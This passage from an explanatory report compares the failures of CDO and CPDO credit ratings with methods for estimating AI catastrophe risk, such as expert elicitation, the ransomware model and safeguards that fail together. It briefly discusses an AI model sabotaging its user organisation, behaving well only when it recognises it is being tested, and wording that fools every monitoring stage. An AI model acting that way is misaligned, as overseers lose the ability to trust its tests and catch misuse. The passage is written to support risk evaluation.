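| 0% | 0% | Nobody's (independent bonds) | 0.020% | 0.000% |
| 30% | 0% | S&P | 0.053% | 0.000% |
| 15% | 3% | Moody's new simulation model | 0.057% | 0.001% |
| 55% | 0% | Moody's original diversity score | 0.118% | 0.004% |
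| 30% | 20% | Fitch's original model | 0.288% | 0.068% |

With $50 million of subordination, the second row maps to a AAA rating and the last row to BBB+, seven steps lower. The rows differ only in the asset correlation between industries, which is 0 in the second row and 20 per cent in the last. At 20 per cent, one default raises the chance that a bond in another industry defaults from 2.8 to about 7 per cent. An agency would need records of a great many defaults, from good and bad years, to tell which correlation was right.

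This comparison covers only the pool models, not the agencies' analysis of each deal's cash flows. It also applies expected loss to all three agencies, although S&P and Fitch rated on the probability of default. Fender and Kiff therefore don't claim that real ratings differed by this much, but they warned investors in their 2004 paper not to rely on ratings alone.

#### Why Moody's changed models

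Moody's moved to the copula because CDOs were becoming less diverse. The average diversity score of its CDOs of BBB-type securities fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004, according to Witt. The binomial method became too crude when so few model bonds represented a hundred or more real ones.

Witt preferred a different replacement, a "correlated binomial" that kept the simple formula but added a correlation between the model bonds. He developed it at night and at weekends because the group had almost no time for research. Moody's chose the copula in June 2005 and then used Witt's method as a shortcut for CDOs with complicated cash flows, as Xie and Witt (2005) explain in *Moody's Modeling Approach to Rating Structured Finance Cash Flow CDO Transactions*. They tuned the shortcut to match how lopsided the copula's losses were, because that reproduced the largest losses better than matching the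 variance had.

Witt distrusted the copula because it uses the normal distribution, whose thin tails make extreme events very rare. The problem is worst for highly rated assets. Fender and Kiff show that, at a fixed asset correlation of 30 per cent, the default correlation falls from 19.4 per cent for borrowers with an even chance of default to 4.6 per cent for the safest borrowers they consider. The model therefore treats safe assets as nearly independent, even though a crisis bad enough to make one of them default would probably threaten the others.

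The new copula model could be stricter than the older binomial method. Witt compared the two on a concentrated pool of BBB-type securities with 22 per cent subordination. The copula gave an expected loss of 0.0087 per cent, about twice the binomial figure, and so would have required more protection for a Aaa rating. He concedes that it may have lowered standards for CDOs of higher-rated assets. Witt is defending work he took part in, but the calculation supports his view that the main fault lay in the quality of the mortgages and the data behind the models.

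### What stood in for default data

For corporate bonds, the agencies could take default probabilities from decades of records. Few tranches of mortgage deals had ever defaulted, so Moody's worked backwards from each tranche's existing rating. The rating implied an expected loss. Analysts then assumed a recovery rate and calculated:

default probability = expected loss / (1 − recovery rate)

If a rating implied an expected loss of 1 per cent and investors would recover 30 per cent, the default probability was 1.43 per cent. This procedure was circular, because Moody's gave a tranche a rating that was meant to imply the same losses as on similarly rated corporate bonds, and then used that rating as evidence of what the tranche would lose. If the first rating was too generous, the default probability used in the CDO model was too low.

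The recovery rates came from models too. Gluck and Remeza describe running different cash-flow scenarios through typical deals to see how much each tranche would lose. For a Baa tranche (Moody's equivalent of BBB) that made up less than 5 per cent of a mortgage deal, Moody's assumed that investors would get back 20 to 35 per cent, but many got nothing in the crash.

Correlation was even harder to estimate. For companies, S&P used the historical pattern of defaults, while Fitch and Moody's used share prices. The correlation between two companies' share prices is easy to calculate because there is new data every day. But most of that data comes from ordinary days, and the raters needed to know what happens in a crisis. Mortgage tranches don't have share prices, so the raters couldn't use this method for them.

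Moody's filled this gap with its analysts' opinions. Gluck and Remeza say so openly, writing that "in the absence of meaningful default data" they relied on discussions with specialists and a good deal of common sense. Witt calls the results "educated guesses". According to his reconstruction, which he doesn't consider definitive, Moody's assumed these default correlations between investment-grade securities in 2004 and 2005:

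- 14 per cent between two securities backed by subprime or similar mortgages
- 3 per cent between one of those and a security backed by prime mortgages
- zero between residential and commercial mortgage securities

The analysts Gluck and Remeza warned that deals of the same type from the same year may perform very similarly, because lenders were using the same standards. They also wanted no more than 20 per cent of the underlying loans to come from any one state, with higher limits for California, New York and Texas. These limits were a sensible precaution against a regional slump, but spreading loans across states gave little protection when house prices fell nationwide.

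*Moody's changes correlation assumptions*, in Asset Securitization Report, describes how Moody's began in 2005 to estimate correlations from data on rating changes instead of opinions. Rating changes are much more common than defaults, and if the ratings of two kinds of security tend to fall together, the securities probably share some risk. The estimated asset correlation was 27 per cent for subprime securities issued a year apart and 4 per cent between prime and subprime. But the data came from years when house prices were rising and there were few reasons for mass downgrades. A rating change is also an agency's opinion, so the estimates partly measured Moody's own past behaviour.

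Witt accepts that these figures should have been higher, but says that raising them much would have been hard to justify at the time. Past data didn't support a large increase, and investors were accepting lower and lower interest on CDOs, which suggested that they saw little risk. He adds that Moody's methods nearly always relied on past data because nobody could dispute it. An AI evaluator who has to estimate how likely two safeguards are to fail together will face the same pressure, since a company can always object that they have never done so.

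The mortgage models beneath the CDO models had a similar gap. Coval and colleagues quote an investment manager's account of a call with Fitch in March 2007. Fitch's staff said their subprime model assumed house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year, as they had for fifty years. When asked what would happen if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent a year for a long time, they said the model would break down completely.

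### CDOs built from other tranches

By 2006, 55 per cent of CDOs by value were backed by other structured securities, up from 2.6 per cent in 1998, according to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite. A CDO that holds tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared. Coval and colleagues argue that a CDO of mortgage tranches is in effect a CDO-squared, because the tranches are themselves slices of a pool of loans.

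"The Economics of Structured Finance" illustrates the appeal of repackaging junior tranches with two $1 bonds, each with a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. If the bonds default independently, a junior tranche that loses its dollar when either one defaults has a 19 per cent chance of default, which makes it hard to sell. A bank can pool it with an identical junior tranche from another pair of bonds and divide the pool into new senior and junior tranches. The new senior tranche defaults only if both of the original junior tranches do. If all four bonds are independent, the chance of that is 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6 per cent, so half of the repackaged debt is safer than the original bonds. As with a single round of slicing, the benefit disappears if the bonds always default together.

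Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 pools like the 100-bond one in their earlier example. They combined the pools' mezzanine tranches, which just reached investment grade on the original assumptions, into a CDO-squared that was 94 per cent AAA. When they doubled the simulated bonds' chance of default from 5 to 10 per cent, the original mezzanine tranches lost 8 per cent of their expected payoff, but the CDO-squared's own mezzanine tranche, rated AAA, lost half of its.

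The simulation made the CDO-squared look safer than it was, because it assumed that bonds in different pools were independent. Mortgages across the United States all depended to some extent on national house prices. Pooling thousands of mortgages makes this shared influence more important, because borrowers' individual bad luck averages out and the pool's losses then depend almost entirely on M, the state of the economy.

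Under the copula, tranches from different pools can behave almost like a single security even when the mortgages are only loosely linked. Suppose there are 100 very large pools of mortgages, and every mortgage has the same 2.81 per cent chance of default, 45 per cent recovery rate and 20 per cent asset correlation as before. If M is −1, about 5.1 per cent of the mortgages in every pool default, and each pool loses 2.8 per cent. If M is −2, 12.8 per cent default, and each pool loses 7 per cent. In all 100 pools, a tranche that absorbs losses between 4 and 6 per cent loses nothing in the first case and is wiped out in the second.

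Moody's assumed a 14 per cent default correlation between subprime tranches, which made even an unlimited number of them equivalent to about seven independent ones. If each tranche has a 5 per cent chance of default, the chance that all seven default is less than 1 in a billion if they are independent, but 1 in 20 if in fact either all of them default or none do.

Most of the securities lost value together. Coval and colleagues cite an index of 20 BBB-rated subprime securities that fell from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

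## Estimating AI catastrophe risk from scenarios and expert judgement

Moody's analysts filled the gaps in their default data with educated guesses, and an AI evaluator has to guess far more. The evaluator can break a feared event, such as an AI-enabled epidemic, into steps, estimate each step from the best evidence available, and multiply the results. The guesses may still be wrong, but others can see and challenge each one.

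### From a feared event to a number

Suppose an evaluator wants the yearly chance that terrorists cause an epidemic with the help of one company's model. The evaluator guesses that four groups a year will try, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of getting past the company's safeguards. A group that gets past them has a 5 per cent chance of producing a dangerous virus, and a release has a 10 per cent chance of killing more than 100,000 people. Multiplying the four figures gives 0.002, or a 1 in 500 chance each year.

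The figures need different kinds of evidence. Police and intelligence records give some idea of how many groups might try. Testers can attack the model themselves to measure how often attackers get past the safeguards. A controlled trial can show how much a model helps beginners with similar but harmless laboratory work. The evaluator mostly has to ask epidemiologists how far a released virus would spread.

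Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking experts for probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early AI risk models must rely heavily on it because many of the risks have no precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses it to estimate the risks of power plants, but nuclear engineers can also draw on decades of records for pumps and valves.

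### A model of AI-assisted ransomware

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind for SaferAI, covering attacks from simple email fraud to state espionage. Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. One covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals steal a company's data, lock its files and demand payment.

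Murray and colleagues started with a scenario in which AI gives attackers no real help. They assumed there were about 700 criminal affiliates worldwide and counted roughly 200 of them as skilled groups of about ten people. They estimated that about ten of these groups attack businesses of this size, both steal and lock data, and break in through known software flaws.

They estimated the number of attempts in three ways: 150 a year from the hours the work takes, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group would need to stay together. They settled on 200, giving more weight to the first method. So even for a common crime, one of the main inputs was a compromise between estimates that differed by a factor of almost three.

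An attack succeeds only if every step does. Murray and colleagues gave preparation a 100 per cent chance of success and estimated the other nine steps as follows:

| Step | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running hostile software | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining higher access rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding important systems | 70% | 85% | 95% |
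| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathering data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Sending the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Locking files and blocking recovery | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The most likely values multiply to 6.4 per cent. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly in recovery costs. The expected damage is therefore 10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4 per cent × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

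Small uncertainties in each step produce a large uncertainty in the total. Using the low estimate for every input, including the number of groups, attempts and costs, gives about $29,000 a year, while using the high estimates gives $16 billion. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so Murray and colleagues ran a simulation, as the CDO raters had. They drew a random value for every input from its range and repeated this 100,000 times.

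#### Adding AI to the model

Murray and colleagues estimated AI's effect by tying each input to an AI model's results on two sets of hacking tests. They asked experts, for example, how likely attackers would be to get into a network if they had an AI that could solve a particular task. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached gave estimates, discussed them and then revised them. The process was so slow that it covered only the ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also used copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, telling them to answer as five different kinds of specialist.

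With the simulated experts' estimates, the ransomware model gave these results for yearly damage:

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that can solve every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million isn't comparable to the $102 million without AI, because the $102 million is the product of the most likely inputs, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher average. When Murray and colleagues compared simulated averages, they found that AI increased the damage in this scenario. Models have improved a lot since October 2025, so the second row is probably the better guide to the present.

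The choice of experts mattered more than the choice of AI model. Simulated and human experts' probabilities for individual steps differed by only 6 per cent on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and their estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes less than a tenth of the human experts' estimates. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes little sense. An evaluator could use them to draft a risk model quickly, but should not publish their figures without human estimates beside them.

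Murray and colleagues could check their ransomware model against actual ransom totals. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, and the real total in 2024 was $813 million. A model of an AI-enabled epidemic can't be checked this way. The ransomware model also assumes that attackers have full use of the AI and that defenders don't improve. To grade a company's preparedness, an evaluator would have to add the chance that attackers get past its safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding this but leave it out because attackers can still trick even the leading models.

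### What experts expect from AI and epidemics

A panel can also estimate the whole risk at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The institute asked them to estimate the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change under various assumptions.

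| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures by AI companies to stop users from tricking their models, and a law requiring firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they removed almost 90 per cent of the added risk. An AI company can't take credit for all of that reduction, because only a government can pass the screening law.

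The estimates are probably too rough for small differences between them to mean much. The median estimate was lower for enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus than for doing well on a troubleshooting test, even though the first sounds far more dangerous. The institute also recruited some of its experts at workshops on AI and biosecurity, where worried people may be more common.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, before the institute published the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant the risk was now 1.5 per cent. But in a later survey by the institute, the median forecaster again gave about 0.3 per cent for a similar event. The later panel was different and included more generalists, so the surveys don't prove that anyone was inconsistent. They do suggest that an evaluator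 should ask the experts again when a condition comes true, instead of automatically applying their old answers.

Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the later survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The survey accompanied a trial of how much AI helps beginners. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use AI models from mid-2025, including some without their biological safeguards. In the internet group, 6.6 per cent finished all three tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of the AI group.

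If the groups were about equal in size, that means five people against four, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. The trial is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Still, after seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said their estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. An evaluator can therefore use such trials to update a forecast, even though no trial can directly measure the chance of an epidemic.

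### Experts against skilled forecasters

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, have tended to worry less about AI than specialists do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people from both groups for a tournament on threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not bring the groups' views much closer together.

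In a separate exercise, people with opposing views on AI discussed their disagreement. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that might settle the argument, but they expected one of the best candidates to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

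When estimates differ this much, the averaging method largely determines the result. If an evaluator gives the two groups equal weight, the ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 per cent is about 10 per cent. The geometric average, which forecasters often use for small probabilities, is about 1.5 per cent. Neither figure represents what either group believes, so the evaluator should publish both groups' estimates.

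Later results have not settled which group is better at judging AI risk. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. The specialists did better on AI progress, giving the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 24.6 per cent, against 9.7 per cent for the superforecasters. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which both groups had thought unlikely.

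The superforecasters predicted the result of the laboratory trial more accurately than the virologists did. They expected 16 per cent of the AI group to succeed, while the virologists expected 40 per cent. The specialists may be better at predicting what AI will be able to do, and the superforecasters at predicting how hard it is to turn that ability into real-world results, but a single trial is weak evidence for this.

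Experts and superforecasters have converged on AI's general importance, mostly because the superforecasters changed their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the two groups now have nearly identical views of AI's likely effect on society by 2040. Superforecasters expect AI that outperforms most professionals to arrive in 2047, slightly sooner than the experts' 2050. But people can agree on how powerful AI will become and still disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

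In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 near-term questions had almost no relationship to their estimates of any long-run danger, so an evaluator can't use that accuracy to decide whose long-run estimates to trust. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so a large and varied panel is still better than a single expert.

### Safeguards that fail together

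Companies usually rely on several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The benefit depends on how often the safeguards fail for the same reason, just as the safety of a senior tranche depends on how often the underlying loans default together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) checks seven AI safety techniques against seven ways the techniques can fail, and points out that combining techniques with identical weaknesses adds no protection.

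Suppose a company has three safeguards against misuse, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time, like the three bonds in the miniature CDO. Now suppose half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three. That cause occurs 5 per cent of the time, so all three fail together at least that often. Coinciding independent failures add only about 0.01 percentage points.

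| Share of each safeguard's failures with a common cause | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% |

If even a tenth of the failures have a common cause, a complete failure is about 11 times as likely as with independent safeguards. If half do, adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the chance of a complete failure only from 5.01 to 5.00 per cent, while halving the rate of common-cause failures would lower it to about 2.5 per cent. A company therefore often gains more by removing a shared weakness than by adding another safeguard.

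Common causes are easy to imagine at an AI company:

- The company uses one AI model to screen requests, check replies and review the logs. Wording that fools the model at one stage may fool it at all three.
- A thief steals an administrator's password and uses it to switch off the filters, delete the alerts and copy the model.
- Managers bring a release forward by two weeks, and staff skip the safety tests, the security review and the check on the monitoring system.

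In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It didn't consider them a significant danger in that model, but said the same standard would not be good enough for more capable ones. The errors may have had separate causes, but an evaluator should ask whether the same deadline or team caused them.

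The simplest way to allow for common causes is to ask about the safeguards in sequence. Murray and colleagues did this with the steps of an attack, asking how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had. For the three safeguards, an evaluator would first ask how often the request filter fails, and might be told 10 per cent of the time. The evaluator would then ask how often the reply checker fails when the filter has failed. In the 50 per cent case, the answer is 53 per cent, because the common cause accounts for half of the filter's failures and the checker occasionally fails by coincidence in the rest. When both have failed, the log review fails 95 per cent of the time. Multiplying the three figures gives 5 per cent again.

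An evaluator can also measure some of this overlap, which the CDO raters could not do without waiting for a crash. Suppose testers send 1,000 attacks and 100 get past the request filter. If the reply checker also misses 10 per cent of attacks and fails independently, about 10 of those 100 should get past it as well. If 50 do, the two safeguards share a weakness, and the company can no longer object that they have never failed together. These tests won't show what someone with a stolen password could do, so the evaluator also needs to list which safeguards each administrator can switch off.

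### What companies mean by "low"

Some companies now publish assessments of their own catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four dangers. For each, the company describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and which safeguards it has, then gives a verdict in words.

| Danger | Anthropic's verdict, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages the organisation using it | Very low but not negligible |
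| AI speeds up research so much that it destabilises society | Very low |
| People with few resources obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups create new types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic gives no probability for any of these verdicts in its summary. On sabotage, it argues that there was little reason to expect dangerous goals in its leading model, that its tests found none, that the model couldn't have undermined those tests, and that the model had limited ability to reason in secret or carry out long tasks. It then considers eight ways sabotage might happen. The argument is detailed, but its parts aren't independent. If the model could recognise tests and behave well in them, that would weaken the evidence that it had no dangerous goals, and might also weaken the evidence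 about its abilities.

METR reviewed the section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its verdict of "very low" risk, and criticises the rigour of Anthropic's analysis. METR could challenge the reasoning, but it had no figure from Anthropic to compare with its own.

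In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, in which AI models pursue harmful goals in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In a later document on its models, Anthropic explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty, which is a good reason to raise an estimate. Suppose a company is 90 per cent sure that a risk is 1 in 10,000 a year but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100. The weighted average is about 1 in 900, 11 times the figure the company considers most likely.

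Readers can't tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. They also can't tell whether Anthropic would call the 1.5 per cent annual risk in the epidemic survey "low". At that rate, there would be a 14 per cent chance of at least one such epidemic within ten years.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report on ai.rud.is, describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months, and its discovery led Anthropic to replace its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons with a worse one. A calculation that gave the filter a 10 per cent chance of missing each attack would have badly underestimated the risk from anyone who found the gap, because the same attack could have worked every time.

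### The argument over numbers

Critics of numerical estimates can point to the CDO raters, who made guesses look like measurements by reporting them to decimal places. An estimate of AI risk could mislead people similarly, particularly if a company chose the inputs and a regulator treated the result as a limit. A model also leaves out any danger its creators didn't think of. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

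They reply that numbers make disagreement more precise. If one expert calls a risk "low" and another calls it "high", they can't tell why they disagree. If both fill in the same table of steps, they may find that they disagree only about how many groups would try, and can look for evidence on that. A company that never estimates risk also can't show how much its safeguards reduce it. Murray and colleagues note that industries such as nuclear power took decades to develop their methods, though those industries also had accidents to learn from.

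Anyone who calls a risk "very low" has some range of probabilities in mind, so a company that uses such words should state the range. It could define "very low" as less than 1 in 10,000 a year, for example, and admit that the estimate is a judgement.

Comparisons of risk are more reliable than estimates of total risk. In the epidemic example at the start of this section, the evaluator could be wrong by a factor of ten about how many groups would try. Even then, if better safeguards cut an attacker's chance of getting past them from 10 to 5 per cent, the risk from that route halves, provided the number of attempts stays the same. An evaluator can therefore use the model to decide which safeguard to improve first, even when the total risk is too uncertain to publish as a single figure.

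## Testing how far a result depends on its assumptions

An evaluator who bases a figure or grade on guesses needs to know how much the result would change if the guesses were wrong. For a senior CDO tranche, a modest error in one input could halve the estimated risk. The constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), a security that S&P and Moody's rated AAA in 2006 and 2007, was even more sensitive. A small change to any one of several inputs would have dropped its S&P rating below AAA.

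### Uncertain inputs to a correct model

Heitfield (2008), in *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations*, asked how accurate CDO ratings could have been if the raters' main model, the Gaussian copula that critics often blame, were exactly right. An analyst would still have to estimate the model's inputs from past defaults, and small errors in those estimates matter a great deal for the safest tranches.

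In one of Heitfield's examples, a pool holds 100 bonds, each with a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years. If the true asset correlation is 20 per cent, a senior tranche that absorbs losses between 12 and 15 per cent of the pool has a 1.07 per cent chance of default. An analyst who assumed a correlation of 15 per cent would understate the tranche's risk by more than half, and one who assumed 25 per cent would overstate it by 75 per cent. Neither mistake would affect the estimated chance that a single bond defaults.

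Heitfield then simulated how accurate an analyst's estimates would be with realistic data. Moody's records, which began in 1970, covered about seven separate five-year periods, with roughly 400 companies per grade in each. The best data Heitfield considers are similar, with five periods and 400 bonds in each, plus a fairly reliable signal, such as share prices, of how close the surviving companies came to default. The table gives the range containing 90 per cent of the estimates for a senior tranche backed by high-grade bonds and for one of those bonds.

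| Data available to the analyst | Estimates for a bond (truth: 1.00%) | Estimates for a senior tranche (truth: 1.29%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 periods of 400 bonds, with the extra signal | 0.72% to 1.36% | 0.45% to 2.88% |
| 5 periods of 400 bonds, defaults only | 0.48% to 1.95% | 0.33% to 3.89% |
| 20 periods of 100 bonds, defaults only | 0.56% to 1.71% | 0.14% to 4.34% |

Even with the best data, estimates for the tranche range from about a third of the true value to more than double it, while estimates for the bond are off by at most about a third. The tranche is harder to judge because it loses money only when many bonds default together, which rarely happens. Heitfield concludes that the safest CDO notes are probably the hardest to rate accurately. He expects real ratings to be less accurate than the simulated ones, because rating a real pool takes many more inputs and the model may be wrong.

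Zapata and Cifuentes (2016), in *On the Stability of Synthetic CDO Credit Ratings*, simulated synthetic CDOs, which insure debts instead of owning them. They concluded that nobody can make reliable statements about how a tranche will perform, however good the underlying assets. They also warned that a single estimate without a range around it can be especially misleading, a warning that applies to the single letter grades the rating agencies published.

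### A security that raised its bets after losses

The Dutch bank ABN Amro invented the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) in 2006, and S&P rated the first notes, called Surf, AAA that August. The notes paid 2 percentage points a year more than LIBOR, the rate at which banks lent to one another, when AAA corporate bonds paid close to LIBOR. *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (Gordy and Willemann, 2010) explains how the notes could offer such a high return.

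A CPDO put its investors' money in a cash account and used it as security for the insurance it sold against defaults among a large group of investment-grade companies in North America and Europe. It could insure debt worth up to 15 times what the investors had put in. The yearly price of this insurance is called the credit spread, and traders quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 40 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt earns $40,000 a year.

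Every six months the CPDO closed its contracts and sold new ones on an updated list of companies. If spreads had risen in the meantime, it lost money, because it had to buy back insurance at a higher price than it had charged. Cont and Jessen (2012), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations (CPDOs)*, calculate that at full leverage a rise of 15 basis points cost almost 10 per cent of the fund's value, while the default of one company cost 3.6 per cent. A CPDO could therefore fail even if none of the companies it insured defaulted.

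The amount it insured depended on its shortfall, the gap between what it had and what it needed to make all its future payments. A typical rule was:

leverage = multiplier × shortfall / (spread × years remaining)

Suppose the multiplier is 1, the shortfall is $10 million, the spread is 50 basis points and eight years remain. The CPDO insures $250 million of debt, because 0.5 per cent of that for eight years is $10 million. If losses double the shortfall and the spread stays the same, it insures $500 million. If the shortfall closes, the CPDO stops taking risks and holds cash. If its value falls to about 10 per cent of the original investment, it sells everything and returns what is left, which counts as a default.

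ABN Amro itself compared the strategy to doubling the stake after each gambling loss, with which you can usually "bet yourself out of the hole". The strategy had some basis, since spreads on investment-grade companies tend to drift back towards their average after a rise, but it depended on spreads falling before the money ran out.

#### Four ways to lose the AAA

To earn a AAA from S&P, a CPDO had to default within ten years in fewer than 0.728 per cent of simulated runs. In *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, an Australian lawsuit over these notes, the judge, Jagot (2012), sets out the inputs behind S&P's ratings of the first CPDO and two near copies, and what would have happened if S&P had changed one input. S&P ran the model for the first copy but not for the second, which it treated as the same product.

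| Input | S&P's assumption in 2006 | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of spreads | 15% | 25% | Not AAA |
| Average that spreads return to | 40 basis points for one year, then 80 | 40 for two years, then 80 | Not AAA |
| Spread at the start | 36 basis points | 32, the actual level that October | Not AAA |
| Gain from renewing contracts every six months | 7% | None | Below investment grade |

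The alternative assumptions were all plausible. The actual volatility was about 28 per cent. ABN Amro had told S&P that it was 15 per cent, and S&P didn't calculate it, although it easily could have. S&P knew from its own sensitivity test that the AAA rating would fail if the low average lasted two years instead of one, but it assumed one year.

In S&P's model, CPDOs scored better when analysts assumed a higher average spread, even though higher spreads usually mean that investors expect more defaults. The model generated defaults separately from spreads, so a simulated CPDO could collect more for its insurance without paying more claims. S&P had adapted the model from one ABN Amro built for an earlier product, and ABN Amro's own calculations had the same flaw. An evaluator can catch such errors without data by making each input worse and checking that the grade falls.

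#### Spreads the models could not reach

S&P later raised its volatility assumption to 25 per cent, and Gordy and Willemann tested this stricter version. In the model, spreads close about a third of the gap to their long-run average each year, while also moving with random shocks. The shocks follow a bell curve, with the same thin tails as in the copula.

Gordy and Willemann started the model at a spread of 31.6 basis points, the index's level on 20 March 2007, and simulated the following year 10 million times. The simulated spread never passed 102 basis points. Under the model, the chance of passing 70 within six months was less than 1 in 100,000, but the actual spread reached 73.2 by 30 July and was 144.5 by 20 February 2008.

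Spreads had been this high before, so it seems fair to blame a model for missing the event. The indices that CPDOs used began trading only in 2003 and 2004, so their data did not cover the previous downturn. Gordy and Willemann went back further by averaging individual companies' spreads within each rating.

| Date | AA companies | A companies | BBB companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2002 | 49 | 99 | 236 |
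| 20 March 2007 | 11 | 20 | 43 |
| 20 November 2007 | 63 | 54 | 75 |
| 20 February 2008 | 95 | 113 | 152 |
| 15 December 2008 | 187 | 266 | 430 |

Spreads in late 2007 and early 2008 were broadly similar to those of October 2002, though higher for AA companies and lower for BBB ones. They clearly exceeded the earlier peak only later. A rating that was supposed to hold in almost any conditions therefore depended on spreads not returning to their level of five years earlier.

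S&P's model didn't fit the calm years either. Between June 2004 and June 2007, the variance of daily changes in the index was nearly twice what the model implied, and extreme changes were much more common. S&P could have discovered this before the crisis with the data it had. In the later journal version of *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, Gordy and Willemann let volatility vary over time and found that it varied a lot.

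Moody's used a more elaborate model, with a separate spread for each rating grade, but assumed that the spreads moved almost independently. It set the correlation between A and BBB spreads at 8 per cent, but the actual correlation was 39 per cent in 2001–2003 and 66 per cent from 2004 to mid-2007. In 20 million simulations starting in March 2007, the AA, A and BBB spreads never all exceeded their November 2007 levels at the same time.

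#### From AAA to default

In March 2007 the Swiss bank UBS arranged a CPDO that Moody's rated Aaa, which implied less than a 1 in 250,000 chance of default within a year. The CPDO insured only financial companies, including insurers of mortgages and bonds. It became the first CPDO to default when it collapsed on 21 November. Gordy and Willemann identified four of the troubled companies in the pool, and all four were still rated A or better on the day of the collapse. Moody's model assumed that a company's spread depended on its rating, so it could not represent investors losing confidence in companies that Moody's had not downgraded.

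Surf lasted longer because it insured companies from many industries. Gordy and Willemann tracked its performance by calculating the daily value of a close imitation. A $100 investment in the imitation was worth $107.50 in June 2007, $14 in mid-March 2008 and $83 in early May, as spreads fell back. Spreads then rose again, and the imitation hit its default trigger on 20 November 2008. S&P rated the real notes AAA until 20 February 2008, when it cut them to BBB+. It cut them to BBB- on 10 March, when the imitation was worth about $14, and to B in September, then withdrew the rating in October.

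### A coding error that was not the main cause

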